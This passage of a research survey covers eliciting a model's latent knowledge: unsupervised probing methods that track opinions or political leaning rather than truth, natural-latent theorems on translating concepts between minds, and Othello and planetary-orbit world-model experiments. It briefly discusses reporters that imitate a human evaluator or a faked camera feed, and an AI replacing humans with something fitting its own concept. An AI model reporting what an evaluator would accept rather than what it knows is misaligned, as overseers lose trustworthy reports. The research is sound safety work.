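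When people can't label examples reliably, researchers need methods that work without labels. One popular method makes two versions of a question, one with "Yes" added and one with "No", and looks for a direction in the model's internal activity along which the two versions get confident and opposite scores. Truth fits this pattern because a statement and its denial can't both be true, but so does any other yes-or-no property, and the method doesn't specify which one to find. Another method, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), looks for a set of labels that fit together well according to the model. The researchers tested it on pairs of poems where the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. It did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun.

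Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of these methods on two sizes of Llama 3.1. They also tested probes trained on an easy task with known answers, such as judging which of two numbers is larger. In one experiment, each school-level maths problem came with a correct solution and an incorrect one, and the researchers added a character to the prompt who agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2. The methods seem to pick up whatever stands out most in the model's activity, and someone's opinion stands out more than punctuation. This resembles a human simulator, since the answers partly follow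 what a person in the prompt believes.

In another experiment, the researchers used the methods to judge whether political statements were true. Nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The researchers also mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. Ideally, a method would be confident about the maths and unsure about the opinions, but every method that didn't use the correct labels was about as confident about both. So the suggestion that a reporter could call some cases ambiguous is harder to carry out than it sounds.

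Training on easy cases did best in a test of detecting malicious computer commands after seeing few or no malicious examples. Scores give the chance of ranking a safe command sequence above a malicious one, so guessing would score 50%. A probe trained only on comparisons of numbers reached 87% with the larger model, while no other method without the correct labels got above 75%. With the smaller model, the same kind of probe reached only 67%. Canavan and colleagues could measure these differences because they had the correct labels, but without such labels a method could fail and nobody would notice.

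The two reporters remain the usual way to describe the problem. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses them to introduce its proposal, which is to train a language model with evaluators of varying quality and tell it each time how good an evaluator to expect. After training, people would ask the model for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. No such evaluator takes part in the training, so the model would have to extrapolate from worse ones. It might extrapolate to an evaluator who is very thorough but still judges by what the camera shows.

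## Temperature: when two minds' concepts can be translated

A translator can report a diamond's location only if the AI's model contains information that determines it. For some concepts, mathematicians can prove that a model must contain such information if it predicts certain data correctly and meets a few other conditions. The standard example is the temperature of a gas.

In a sealed box of air that has stood undisturbed for an hour, a cubic centimetre holds about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ molecules. Measuring their speeds would be enough to work out the temperature of the whole box to within about a ten-millionth of a degree, and a cubic centimetre from the opposite corner would give the same answer. But if we already know the air's temperature and density, we learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one corner by measuring the exact motion of every molecule in the other. Temperature can therefore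 be worked out from any sizeable part of the gas, and it accounts for what distant parts have in common.

### How alien might an AI's concepts be?

The AI researcher John Wentworth suspects that many concepts are like this. Under his natural abstraction hypothesis, the concepts that many minds will share are summaries that keep the information needed for prediction and leave out the rest. He also thinks each environment contains a definite set of such summaries. A weak or narrow system might use only some of them, but we shouldn't find different systems using endless slight variations.

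In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth guesses that this hypothesis is the main reason he is less pessimistic about AI than Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had written that an AI doesn't build its thoughts from the concepts people use, and that it is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth gives this view a 10–20% chance of being basically right. If it is, he considers a 99% probability of doom reasonable. An AI that cared about keeping "humans" around would care about its own concept of humans, and might replace us with something that fitted the concept equally well but needed fewer resources.

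Yudkowsky's reply was milder than the passage Wentworth quoted. He said he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects less overlap in concepts of what one can do with things, and least of all in concepts that depend on the mind that has them. One of his examples is "easy to understand", which people judge partly by effort. An AI might have nothing like effort, and might instead classify problems by which of seven kinds of method work on them. He thinks that human values and corrigibility (roughly, an AI's willingness to let people correct it) also depend heavily on the mind. When a reader asked for concepts that don't depend on the mind in this way, the examples given were "apple", "gluon" and "marriage".

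Another reader objected that any system that predicts what people do has to model what they want, however different its own mind is. This seems right, but a system can have an accurate concept of human values without holding those values. Yudkowsky suspected that he and Wentworth disagreed less about concepts than about whether current training methods can reliably give an AI any goal its builders intend. Wentworth answered that he doesn't expect current methods to do that either. Their disagreement about concepts therefore seems to be mostly about values and other concepts tied to a particular kind of mind, and much less about concepts of the physical world.

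*Abstractions are not Natural* raises a more general objection, arguing that minds share concepts because the minds are similar, not because the world favours those concepts. The essay imagines a game on a grid of 36 black or white squares, in which a player moves a cursor and can flip the colour of the square it is on. One learner scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white. If its memory is limited, it will probably form the concept of "top half", because a rule about halves is much shorter than 36 separate rules. A second learner scores points for a white rim and a black centre, so it will probably form the concept of "rim" instead. The two learners see the same grid and have the same amount of memory, but neither has any use for the other's concept.

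Wentworth replied that finding different concepts in systems with different goals would refute his hypothesis, but only if the goals required general abilities, which this game doesn't. He thinks capable minds can also overcome differences in their senses. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, for example, but they developed concepts of both as their abilities grew. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test. Unless someone says in advance how general a system's abilities must be, defenders of the hypothesis can dismiss any system with strange concepts as too narrow.

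### Mediation and redundancy

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when a translation between two minds' concepts is certain to exist, rather than which concepts minds will form. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some data but may explain the data with different latent variables. Quine's examples show that equal predictions don't guarantee a translation between two ontologies. Wentworth and Lorell look for the conditions under which Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knows the value of his can work out the value of hers.

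They divide the data into parts. With two parts, X₁ and X₂, these might be the molecules in two corners of the box. A latent Λ mediates between the parts if they are independent once we know its value:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

A latent is redundant if we can work out its value from either part alone:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Here f₁ and f₂ are two procedures, one for each part, that always give the same answer. A latent is natural if it both mediates between the parts and is redundant across them. The temperature of the gas is approximately a natural latent. The colour of a bicycle is roughly redundant across small patches of a photograph of its frame, but it doesn't mediate between them if the patches also share something else, such as the lighting.

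The first theorem is that a mediating latent determines every redundant latent. Suppose Bob's latent mediates and Alice's is redundant. Once Bob's latent is fixed at some value, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But both equal Alice's latent, so they must always match. If two independent quantities always match, neither can vary. (If each had a 30% chance of being "hot" and a 70% chance of being "cold", they would differ 42% of the time.) So for each value of Bob's latent, Alice's has only one possible value.

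The second theorem shows that Alice's latent must be redundant to give her the guarantee she wanted. Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents' latents mediate, since each agent is trying to explain how the parts are related. By the first theorem, if Alice's latent is also redundant, it is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses. To see why no other kind of latent guarantees this, consider that Bob could use X₁ itself. This explains very little, but it does mediate, because once we know X₁, nothing left in it could depend on X₂. Alice's latent would then have to be a function of X₁. Bob could equally have used X₂, so her latent must also be a function of X₂, which makes it redundant.

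If Bob uses X₁ as his latent, he might store the position and speed of every molecule in one corner of the box. Anyone could calculate the temperature from what he stores, but Bob might never do so. He would be like Dennett's Martian, who had all the information about the stockbroker but no concept of belief. So the theorems show that a translation exists, but they don't show that Bob shares Alice's concept.

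Wentworth and Lorell also give a separate, less formal argument that minds will often share natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest latent that mediates, so a mind with limited capacity to pass information around will tend to use it when predicting one part of the world from another. It is also the largest latent that is redundant, so it suits a mind that can't rely on any single observation. They add that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, and so must have mostly narrowed down the possible meanings before hearing the word. This is good evidence that people share concepts, but weaker evidence that an AI would share them, because people also have similar brains.

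### Two thousand coin flips

Real data rarely satisfy either condition exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell allow for errors and measure them in bits. The mediation error is how much one part still tells us about the other once we know the latent. The redundancy error is H(Λ | X), the average uncertainty about the latent that remains after we have seen one part. If Bob's latent has mediation error ε_med and Alice's has a redundancy error of at most ε_red for each part, then the uncertainty that remains about hers once we know his is at most

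ε_med + 2ε_red

They illustrate this with Carol, who flips a biased coin 1,000 times and notes the median result, the side that came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Before flipping, she considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely.

The bias mediates perfectly between the two batches, because they are independent once we know it. The median of the first batch is approximately redundant, because the first batch determines it and the second batch nearly always has the same median. We can estimate the bias to within about 0.03 from a thousand flips, so the second batch leaves real doubt about the first batch's median only when the coin is close to fair, with a bias between about 0.47 and 0.53. That range covers 6% of the possible biases, and within it there is up to one bit of uncertainty, which suggests an average of about 0.06 bits. Wentworth and Lorell's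 exact calculation gives 0.058.

With ε_med = 0 and ε_red = 0.058, someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits, so the bound is conservative.

Suppose Bob thinks in terms of biases and Alice only in terms of medians. We can translate Bob's concept into Alice's almost perfectly, but we can't translate hers into his, because the median will almost certainly be heads whether the coin lands heads 55% or 95% of the time. Alice's concept is redundant but doesn't mediate, since we can predict the second batch much better if we know the first had 950 heads than if we know only that its median was heads.

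### Two bits that usually agree

The method works badly when each part contains too little information. Suppose X₁ is a fair coin flip and X₂ is a copy of it that is wrong 10% of the time. Alice might take X₁ as her latent. It mediates, but someone who sees only X₂ will guess X₁ wrong 10% of the time, so the redundancy error is H(0.1), or about 0.47 bits.

No choice of latent removes the error entirely. An exactly redundant latent must satisfy f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) in every case that can occur. Either value of X₁ can occur with either value of X₂, so f₁ and f₂ must give the same output for every input. The latent therefore has only one possible value. Knowing it leaves X₁ and X₂ related, so it doesn't mediate.

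*Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, a post from June 2026, connects this case to older results in information theory. The two bits share 0.531 bits of information, but there is nothing that both observers can extract with certainty. The simplest latent that fully explains their relationship is a hidden fair bit that each of them copies with an error rate of about 5%. Together, the two bits carry 0.873 bits of information about this hidden bit, so explaining their relationship takes more information than the 0.531 bits they share.

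| Alice's latent | Uncertainty left after seeing X₁ | Uncertainty left after seeing X₂ | Shared information left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ itself | 0 | 0.47 bits | 0 |
| The hidden bit | 0.30 bits | 0.30 bits | 0 |
| A constant | 0 | 0 | 0.53 bits |

Even a little noise rules out an exact natural latent. If X₂ is a copy of X₁ except for a 1% chance that a new coin flip replaces it, the two share 0.955 bits of information, but the observers can't extract anything with certainty.

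More data usually helps. If each observer had eleven noisy copies of the hidden bit instead of one, most of the copies would be wrong in fewer than one in 100,000 cases, and the redundancy error would be below a thousandth of a bit. Temperature works well for the same reason. Even a small chunk of gas contains an enormous number of molecules.

More data helps less when the latent can take any value on a continuous scale. A follow-up from July 2026, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, measures redundancy error differently, by how much a second observer's data would add to what the first already knows about the latent. Suppose the latent is a coin's exact bias and each observer has a long series of flips. Seeing the other observer's flips doubles the data and halves the variance of the estimate, which adds half a bit of information however many flips each had. The post proves a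 similar result for pairs of measurements that follow a bell curve. If a latent fully explains why they agree, its redundancy error approaches half a bit as the correlation between them approaches 1. A latent that leaves some of the agreement unexplained can reduce the larger of its two errors to about a fifth of a bit.

The author concludes that two observers with different views never have exactly the same concept. This is true, but it hardly matters for temperature, because the missing half-bit concerns digits around the ten-millionth of a degree. It matters more when the views have less in common. If the correlation between the two measurements is 0.5, they share about 0.21 bits, and a latent that explains all of this shared information has an error of about 0.29 bits for each observer. The author suggests testing this mathematics on the representations that neural networks learn, but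 has not yet done so.

### What Alice and Bob have to agree on

The theorems require Alice and Bob to make exactly the same predictions, and approximate agreement isn't always enough. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a channel with a million random input bits and a million output bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's theory a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰. The million bits are very nearly a natural latent for Alice, while for Bob a latent that contains no information is very nearly natural. Yet by the standard measure their predictions are only about 50 bits apart. If they watched the channel, every output bit that matched its input would double the odds in favour of Alice's theory, so after 50 matches Bob would consider the two theories equally likely.

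The post describes a partial fix, which is to construct the latents so that Alice and Bob approximately agree on what each value of a latent implies about the data. One reader doubted that the original result was a problem, because a single short paper reporting a decisive experiment can change how neuroscientists model the brain. That seems right for a learner changing its mind. But a person and an AI that agreed on every ordinary prediction could still have very different concepts if each gave almost no weight to a possibility the other took for granted.

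Alice and Bob must also divide the data in the same way. Suppose there are two boxes of gas at unrelated temperatures, with two thermometers in each. If X₁ contains one reading from each box and X₂ contains the other two, the natural latent is the pair of temperatures. But if X₁ contains both readings from the first box and X₂ contains both from the second, the two parts have nothing in common, and neither temperature appears in the natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents can agree on how to divide the data, usually by region of space or period of time.

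Finally, a translation can exist and still be useless in practice. Suppose X₁ and X₂ both contain the same very large number, which is the product of two primes. Bob's latent is the number and Alice's is the pair of primes. Both are exact natural latents, and each determines the other. Multiplying two primes is easy, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to factor a very large number. Wentworth himself worries that a faithful translation of human concepts might be too long to fit inside an AI. The reporter in the SmartVault could face the same difficulty.

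Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem could still help people find out what an AI knows, because it requires only that people's concept be redundant and that the AI's mediate. Neither concept has to meet both conditions. The remaining difficulty, which a commenter pointed out in an online discussion of *Natural Latents*, is that people often care about things that typical sensor readings don't determine, such as whether the diamond in a perfectly faked video is still there.

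### Does temperature depend on who is looking?

Some critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis argue that even temperature depends on choices an observer makes. Physicists define a gas's entropy by counting the microscopic arrangements of its molecules that look the same on a large scale. Positions and velocities vary continuously, so physicists first have to divide their possible values into small cells, which is called coarse-graining. Classical mechanics doesn't specify the size of the cells or which arrangements to group together, so the critics conclude that different observers could end up with different large-scale variables.

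The size of the cells turns out not to affect temperature. Entropy is S = k log W, where W is the number of arrangements and k is a constant. Temperature, T, depends on how quickly entropy rises as the gas gains energy, E, while its volume and number of molecules stay the same:

1/T = ΔS/ΔE

Smaller cells multiply W by the same factor at every energy. This adds a constant to S and leaves ΔS unchanged, so observers who choose different cell sizes calculate the same temperature.

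The choice of which arrangements to group together is harder to dismiss. Wentworth answers in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) that the gas itself determines which summaries are useful for prediction. Every collision between two molecules magnifies any uncertainty about how they are moving. If each collision made an error ten times larger, an error of one part in 10²⁰ would grow as large as the quantity itself after 20 collisions, and a molecule of air has billions of collisions per second. An observer's knowledge of individual molecules therefore soon becomes useless. The total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box remain useful because collisions can't change them. Wentworth argues that this would be just as true for an alien or a superintelligence, because neither could measure the molecules perfectly.

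This is a strong argument, but it holds only over a certain range of times. Just after someone stirs the air, its currents matter as well as its energy. Over a whole day, heat leaks through the walls, and the temperature of the room becomes a better guide than the energy the gas started with. Wentworth and Lorell allow for this in a more general example, in which part of a system's state almost certainly stays the same over some period while the rest becomes thoroughly mixed up. The part that stays the same is approximately a natural latent between the start and end of that period. So an observer chooses a timescale, and a mind that cared only about the next billionth of a second would need different concepts. But once two observers have chosen the same timescale, the gas determines what they need to keep track of.

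The critics also point out that a box of light has a temperature even though it contains no molecules, so temperature isn't simply the average energy of moving molecules. But a natural latent can be a different microscopic quantity in each system, as long as it connects that system's parts. A more serious limitation, which Wentworth lists among the unsolved problems, is that natural latents may identify the variables that belong in a high-level theory without providing its laws. An agent could know to track a gas's pressure, volume and temperature without knowing the equation that relates them.

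### Tables, pawns and choices

Few everyday things are as uniform as a gas. Suppose X₁ is a view of the left half of a café table and X₂ is a view of the right half. The fact that it's a table doesn't mediate between them, because the left half also shows the height, colour and material of the right half. A fuller description, such as "a round oak table, 75 centimetres high, by the window", mediates much better. But it is less redundant, because someone who sees only one half may not be certain that the whole table is round.

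The general concept of a table does better when each part of the data is a large collection of different tables. Any large collection shows roughly what tables tend to be like, just as a thousand coin flips show roughly what the coin's bias is. Once we know what tables tend to be like, we can learn little more about one collection from another, unless both come from the same furniture shop. On this account, two learners who have seen many tables may well be able to translate between their general concepts of a table, even if they classify a few odd pieces of furniture differently. Trout-turkeys fail this test because their two halves share almost no information for a latent to explain.

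Some concepts depend on what people do with an object. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives the example of a pawn, which can be any piece of wood that the players agree to treat as one. A learner that had seen only photographs of the wood might never form the concept, because they don't show how a pawn moves. Any large collection of chess games does show this, so a learner that had seen the games would probably form the concept if it needed to predict the moves.

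Choices are a harder case. Wanting light to read by helps explain several things the woman in the café does, such as taking the chair by the window and later moving a lamp closer. But neither action alone reveals what she wants, since she might have taken that chair for the view. Watching her for longer would help, although two good predictors might still disagree about what she wants, as Jones and Brown did about Ella. If "she had a choice" means that the same atoms could have led to two different futures, it isn't even approximately redundant, because a recording shows only the future that happened.

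A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* similarly argued that "love" and "humor" may be natural concepts for people but not for an AI with a different kind of mind. The theorems don't settle this. If some concept of humour were redundant across what makes people laugh in the cinema and what they say about the film afterwards, the latents of an AI that could predict both would have to contain enough information to work out what people find funny. That would be enough for a translation, even if the AI never found anything funny itself.

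## Othello boards and planetary orbits: what networks learn about worlds we know

Researchers can prove mathematically when a translation between two ontologies must exist, but only by experiment can they learn which concepts a trained network contains. Such experiments are easiest when they already know the right answer. Nobody can list everything in the world that produced a library of text, but the world of a board game is just the position on the board. A short program can calculate that position from the moves, and researchers can compare it square by square with a network's internal activity. Planetary orbits have a similar advantage because a few numbers and Newton's laws determine how the planets move.

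These small worlds also test whether an AI would share human concepts more fairly than language models do. A network trained only on lists of moves can't have learned the concept of a board from someone's description of one.

### A network that never saw the board

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares, starting with two black and two white discs in the centre. A player must place each new disc so that it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of her own. She then flips the trapped discs to her colour. For example, if a row contains black, white, white and an empty square, Black can play on the empty square and turn the row into four black discs. A disc can change colour many times, so its present colour may depend on a long series of moves.

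Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network was a transformer, the type behind most language models. It was small by current standards, with 25.3 million weights according to *From States to Dynamics* (2026). Each game was a list of squares, and each square had its own arbitrary code, so the input did not explicitly show that C4 is next to C5, or that there was a board at all.

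Before training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 93% of the time. After training, the rate fell to 0.01% in games outside the training data. To check for memorisation, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without any games that began with it. That network's top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate above 20% in every layer, only slightly better than the roughly 27% on an untrained network. Non-linear probes, which have an extra layer, had an error rate of only 1.7% in the best layer of the network, compared with about 25% on the untrained one. The researchers concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially non-linear form.

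A non-linear probe can do some calculation itself, so *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the probe, rather than the network, might have computed the board. This is less likely because the same kind of probe did poorly at working out the board from the untrained network's activity. For more direct evidence, the researchers picked a disc in the middle of a game and adjusted the network's activity in small steps until the probe reported the other colour, then let the network finish its calculation.

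If the network relied on the activity that the probe was reading, its predictions should now have fit the edited board. The researchers counted as errors every move it predicted that was illegal on that board and every legal move it missed. Its predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the researchers changed its activity and 0.12 afterwards. The method also worked for boards that no legal game could produce, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

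### Mine and theirs

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, went back to linear probes on the same network but labelled each disc as the current player's or the opponent's instead of black or white. The accuracy of the best linear probe rose from 75% to 99.6%, slightly higher than the 98.7% of the best non-linear probe.

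The relabelling made such a difference because a disc's colour depends on two facts together:

| Whose turn is it? | Whose disc is it? | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Black's | mine | black |
| Black's | theirs | white |
| White's | mine | white |
| White's | theirs | black |

Suppose the network's activity contains a number m, which is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and a number t, which is +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. A linear probe for black computes am + ct + b, where a, c and b are constants, and the result must be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. For a black disc, the result is a + c + b on Black's turn and −a − c + b on White's. These add up to 2b, so b must be positive. For a white disc, the two results also add up to 2b, so b must be negative. No linear probe can meet both requirements, but a non-linear one can, for example by multiplying m by t.

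So the network did represent the board in a simple form, but it sorted the discs into "mine" and "theirs", which Li and colleagues hadn't tried. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between these categories and black and white. "Mine" and "theirs" make the rules shorter to describe, because a move is legal when it traps a line of their discs against one of mine, while the same rule in terms of black and white needs a version for each color. A person playing the game could easily think in the same way as the network. But a researcher who had tried only linear probes for black and white might have concluded that the network had no concept of the board.

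*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measured the same network again and found that the black-and-white probe, at 74.5%, was less accurate than predicting the board from where the players had placed their discs, without working out any flips. The earlier 75% therefore shouldn't be read as partial success. The corresponding probe for "mine" and "theirs" reached 98.6%, which is good evidence that the network tracks the flips.

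Nanda and colleagues also found a simpler way to change the network's moves. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the current player's, they added the "mine" direction for that square to the activity in each layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc and reduced the errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

Other researchers have found representations of the board in other networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and reported that the models learned the board's layout with up to 99% accuracy and represented it with very similar features. All seven were transformers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated types of learner would be. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) cites earlier work that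 found linear representations of the board even in a single-layer transformer.

The internal board doesn't explain everything the original network does. From about the middle of the game, the network often gets the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the first one where a probe can read the whole board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it also uses shortcuts, since most empty squares are legal moves late in the game. But editing the internal board still changed its predictions in late positions, so it seems to use both the board and shortcuts.

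### Which positions count as the same?

These experiments show that the board affects the network's predictions in the game it was trained on. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network also relies on the board when it learns a new task. Their test uses only the network's behaviour, so they didn't have to guess how it represents the board.

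The simplest version has a counter that moves along a line of five positions. If it starts at position 1, "right, right, left" and "stay, stay, right" both take it to position 2. The researchers first trained a network to predict the next step in such sequences. They then gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network a little further on 100 labelled examples. A network that relies on the position should give the same label to any two sequences that end at the same position. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels to distinguish patterns in the network's answers from chance.

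The test produces two scores, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The first measures how consistently the network gives the same answer for the same state, and the second measures how well it separates different states. On the five-position line, the transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, while the LSTM, an older design, scored 0.78 and 0.92. An LSTM has to carry a running summary from step to step, while a transformer can look back over the whole sequence. This may explain why the LSTM relied more on the position.

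In Othello, the states are boards. The transformer's top prediction was legal 99.9% of the time, but it did poorly on the test:

| | Same answer for the same board | Different answers for different boards |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer that had learned the game | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer with random starting weights | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Learning the game hadn't made the network more consistent about identical boards, and it had made the network more likely to treat different boards alike. Two different boards can allow exactly the same moves, and Vafa and colleagues suspected that the network was grouping boards by their legal next moves. Consistent with this, the transformer scored 0.46 at separating boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 at separating boards with different ones. The other four types of network showed the same pattern. When the researchers trained a network to reproduce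 the board, its incorrect boards often still allowed exactly the right moves.

This coarser grouping suits the training task. Shalizi and Crutchfield's simplest predictive states group histories that give the same odds for the future. If "the future" means only the next move in a random game, each group contains the histories that lead to boards with the same legal moves. If it means the rest of the game, boards with the same legal moves now usually belong in different groups, because they will allow different moves later.

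The test is limited because boards with the same legal moves may resemble each other in other ways, which could also lead a network to give them similar answers. All the boards came from the first ten moves of a game, and 100 examples are very few. With much more data, a transformer that had first learned the game identified which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. The network had therefore learned something about the board that it could reuse, even if it didn't use it after only a few examples.

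Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, help explain why both groups of researchers found what they did. They asked why a network would represent squares that don't affect the next legal moves, and identified three ways in which training can produce any feature:

- The feature helps predict the next move.
- It helps predict a later move, when the network can look back at its activity for the present one.
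- It is useful at some other point in the game, and the network runs the same calculation at every point because it uses the same weights throughout.

The researchers retrained the network from the same starting point and measured how much each of these three contributed. For squares that didn't matter to the next move, the first had no clear effect, but the other two did. The combined effect was smaller than for squares that did matter, and probes read the irrelevant squares less accurately. So the network learns the whole board but represents the squares it needs for the next move more clearly than the rest.

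### Good orbits and nonsense forces

Vafa and colleagues also tested networks on the solar system. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses and could predict them very accurately. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the Sun and each planet:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the Sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The researchers wanted to know whether a network that could predict orbits had also learned about this force.

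Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet, and used a program that searches for simple formulas to fit those outputs. Across five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't include distance, and another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). When the researchers instead used a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program found Newton's law all five times.

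A planet's mass hardly affects its path, so the network couldn't work out the mass from the positions. To keep the task fair, the researchers included two correct forces from every test orbit in the training data. Only the distance changes within an orbit, so the network could have used those two examples to scale its answers. The researchers concluded that the network had learned a collection of rules of thumb instead of a single law.

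Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame part of the failure on how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own code. At the start of training, the codes for neighbouring intervals were no more alike than the codes for distant ones. Even after training, the best linear estimate of a coordinate from its code explained only 86% of the variation. Such a poor map would make it hard to calculate distances, and therefore forces. However, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the map could exist in a non-linear form, and the history of the Othello probes is a good reason to take that possibility seriously.

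Liu and colleagues trained new networks on plain numerical coordinates and varied how many past positions each could use. They then used linear probes to look for the force and for the measurements of the ellipse, such as its length and width. A score of 1 means a perfect reading:

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

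The difference makes sense given what each network had to work with. Over a short interval Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

2 × (current position) − (previous position) + acceleration × (Δt)²

A network that receives only two positions has to work out the acceleration, which depends on the force, while one that receives 100 can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. Fitting an ellipse also gave better predictions, because it is less sensitive to noise.

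Liu and colleagues treat the ellipses as a failure to learn Newton's physics, and expect a network that has learned about forces to cope better with unfamiliar situations. But the planets in their simulations do move in ellipses, so the network with 100 positions had also found a real pattern. The two networks had the same task and learned from the same kind of orbits, but one design choice led them to rely on different concepts. In this case the concepts can be translated, since anyone who knows the ellipse and the planet's place on it can calculate the force. Two positions were enough only because every simulated sun had the same mass. The suns in Vafa and colleagues' simulations had different masses, so a network would have needed at least a third position to work out how strongly each one pulled.

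In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the original network had learned about the force after all, and that the extra training erased this knowledge. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged and read the force from it with a linear probe. On solar systems unlike those in training, the probe's readings correlated at 0.91 with the true force. A linear probe given only the raw positions reached 0.45, so much of the first probe's accuracy came from what the network had computed. After extra training of the kind Vafa and colleagues used, the network's own outputs correlated at only 0.05 with the true force.

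The probe didn't recover Newton's law exactly. Its readings were off by about 25% on average, and the formula that best fitted them combined a 1/r² term with other terms that aren't in the law. The explanation for the erasure is also incomplete. Internò and colleagues say the extra training data included only one mass for the star, so the network could do well without using everything it had learned. That fits the experiment on our own solar system, but Vafa and colleagues report using stars of between 0.5 and 5 solar masses in the experiment that produced the strange formulas.

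Internò and colleagues also found that extra training can make a network look better than it is. One network was so bad at predicting simulated supernovae that a probe could hardly read the energy from its activity, with a correlation of about 0.2. After extra training, the correlation was 0.71. Extra training is therefore an unreliable test of what a network has already learned, although it shows what the network can easily learn. Researchers could test whether the network that predicts orbits uses the force that the probe can read by changing the force in the network's activity, as they did with the board in Othello, and checking whether the predicted orbit bends accordingly.

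### How much small networks can tell us

A network can predict accurately because it has a full model of the world in unexpected terms, such as "mine" and "theirs", or because it has a coarser model that is good enough for the training task. The difference matters when people want to use the network for another task. A network that distinguished boards only by their legal moves would predict those moves perfectly, but nobody could use it to count the discs.

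The positive results are the easiest to apply to larger networks. If a network with 25 million weights can learn the layout of a board from lists of moves, there is no general reason a larger one couldn't learn about objects it has never seen. The failures are less informative because many may come from details such as how the researchers encoded positions or how much of the past the network could use.

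The amount of data also matters. Li and colleagues used about 140,000 championship games for a second network, holding back a fifth for testing. It predicted illegal moves 5% of the time, and even the best non-linear probe got more than 9% of the squares wrong. Language models have far more data, but it covers few parts of the real world as thoroughly as 20 million random games covered Othello. However, a language model also has to predict many kinds of text. Rofin and colleagues' findings suggest that a network keeps information when it is useful elsewhere, so varied tasks might lead to a fuller model of the world, though no experiment on Othello alone has shown this.

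Vafa and colleagues ran a small experiment with three leading language models of 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's path and the correct force at 10 of 450 points, and asked it to predict the force at the others. Most of the answers were poor. But the experiment used only five solar systems, the prompt didn't mention that the numbers were forces, and newer models have since replaced all three.

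Large networks are hard to study mainly because nobody has a complete list of the right answers. The Othello researchers knew the true board, so they could try a second set of categories and see at once that it worked better. Someone looking for the concept of a diamond in a language model has to guess which categories to try, and can't easily tell a missing concept from a badly chosen label. *MetaOthello* (2026) is a step towards more complicated worlds where the answers are still known. It defines a family of games on the same board that differ in their starting positions, which moves are legal and how a move affects the discs. The same list of moves can produce different boards in different games, and researchers can test how one network represents several worlds at once.

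## Whether different networks arrive at the same representation

Researchers can compare networks with each other even when they have no known right answer, such as the true Othello board, to check them against. If networks trained on different data organise things in the same way, that is some evidence that the organisation comes from the world.

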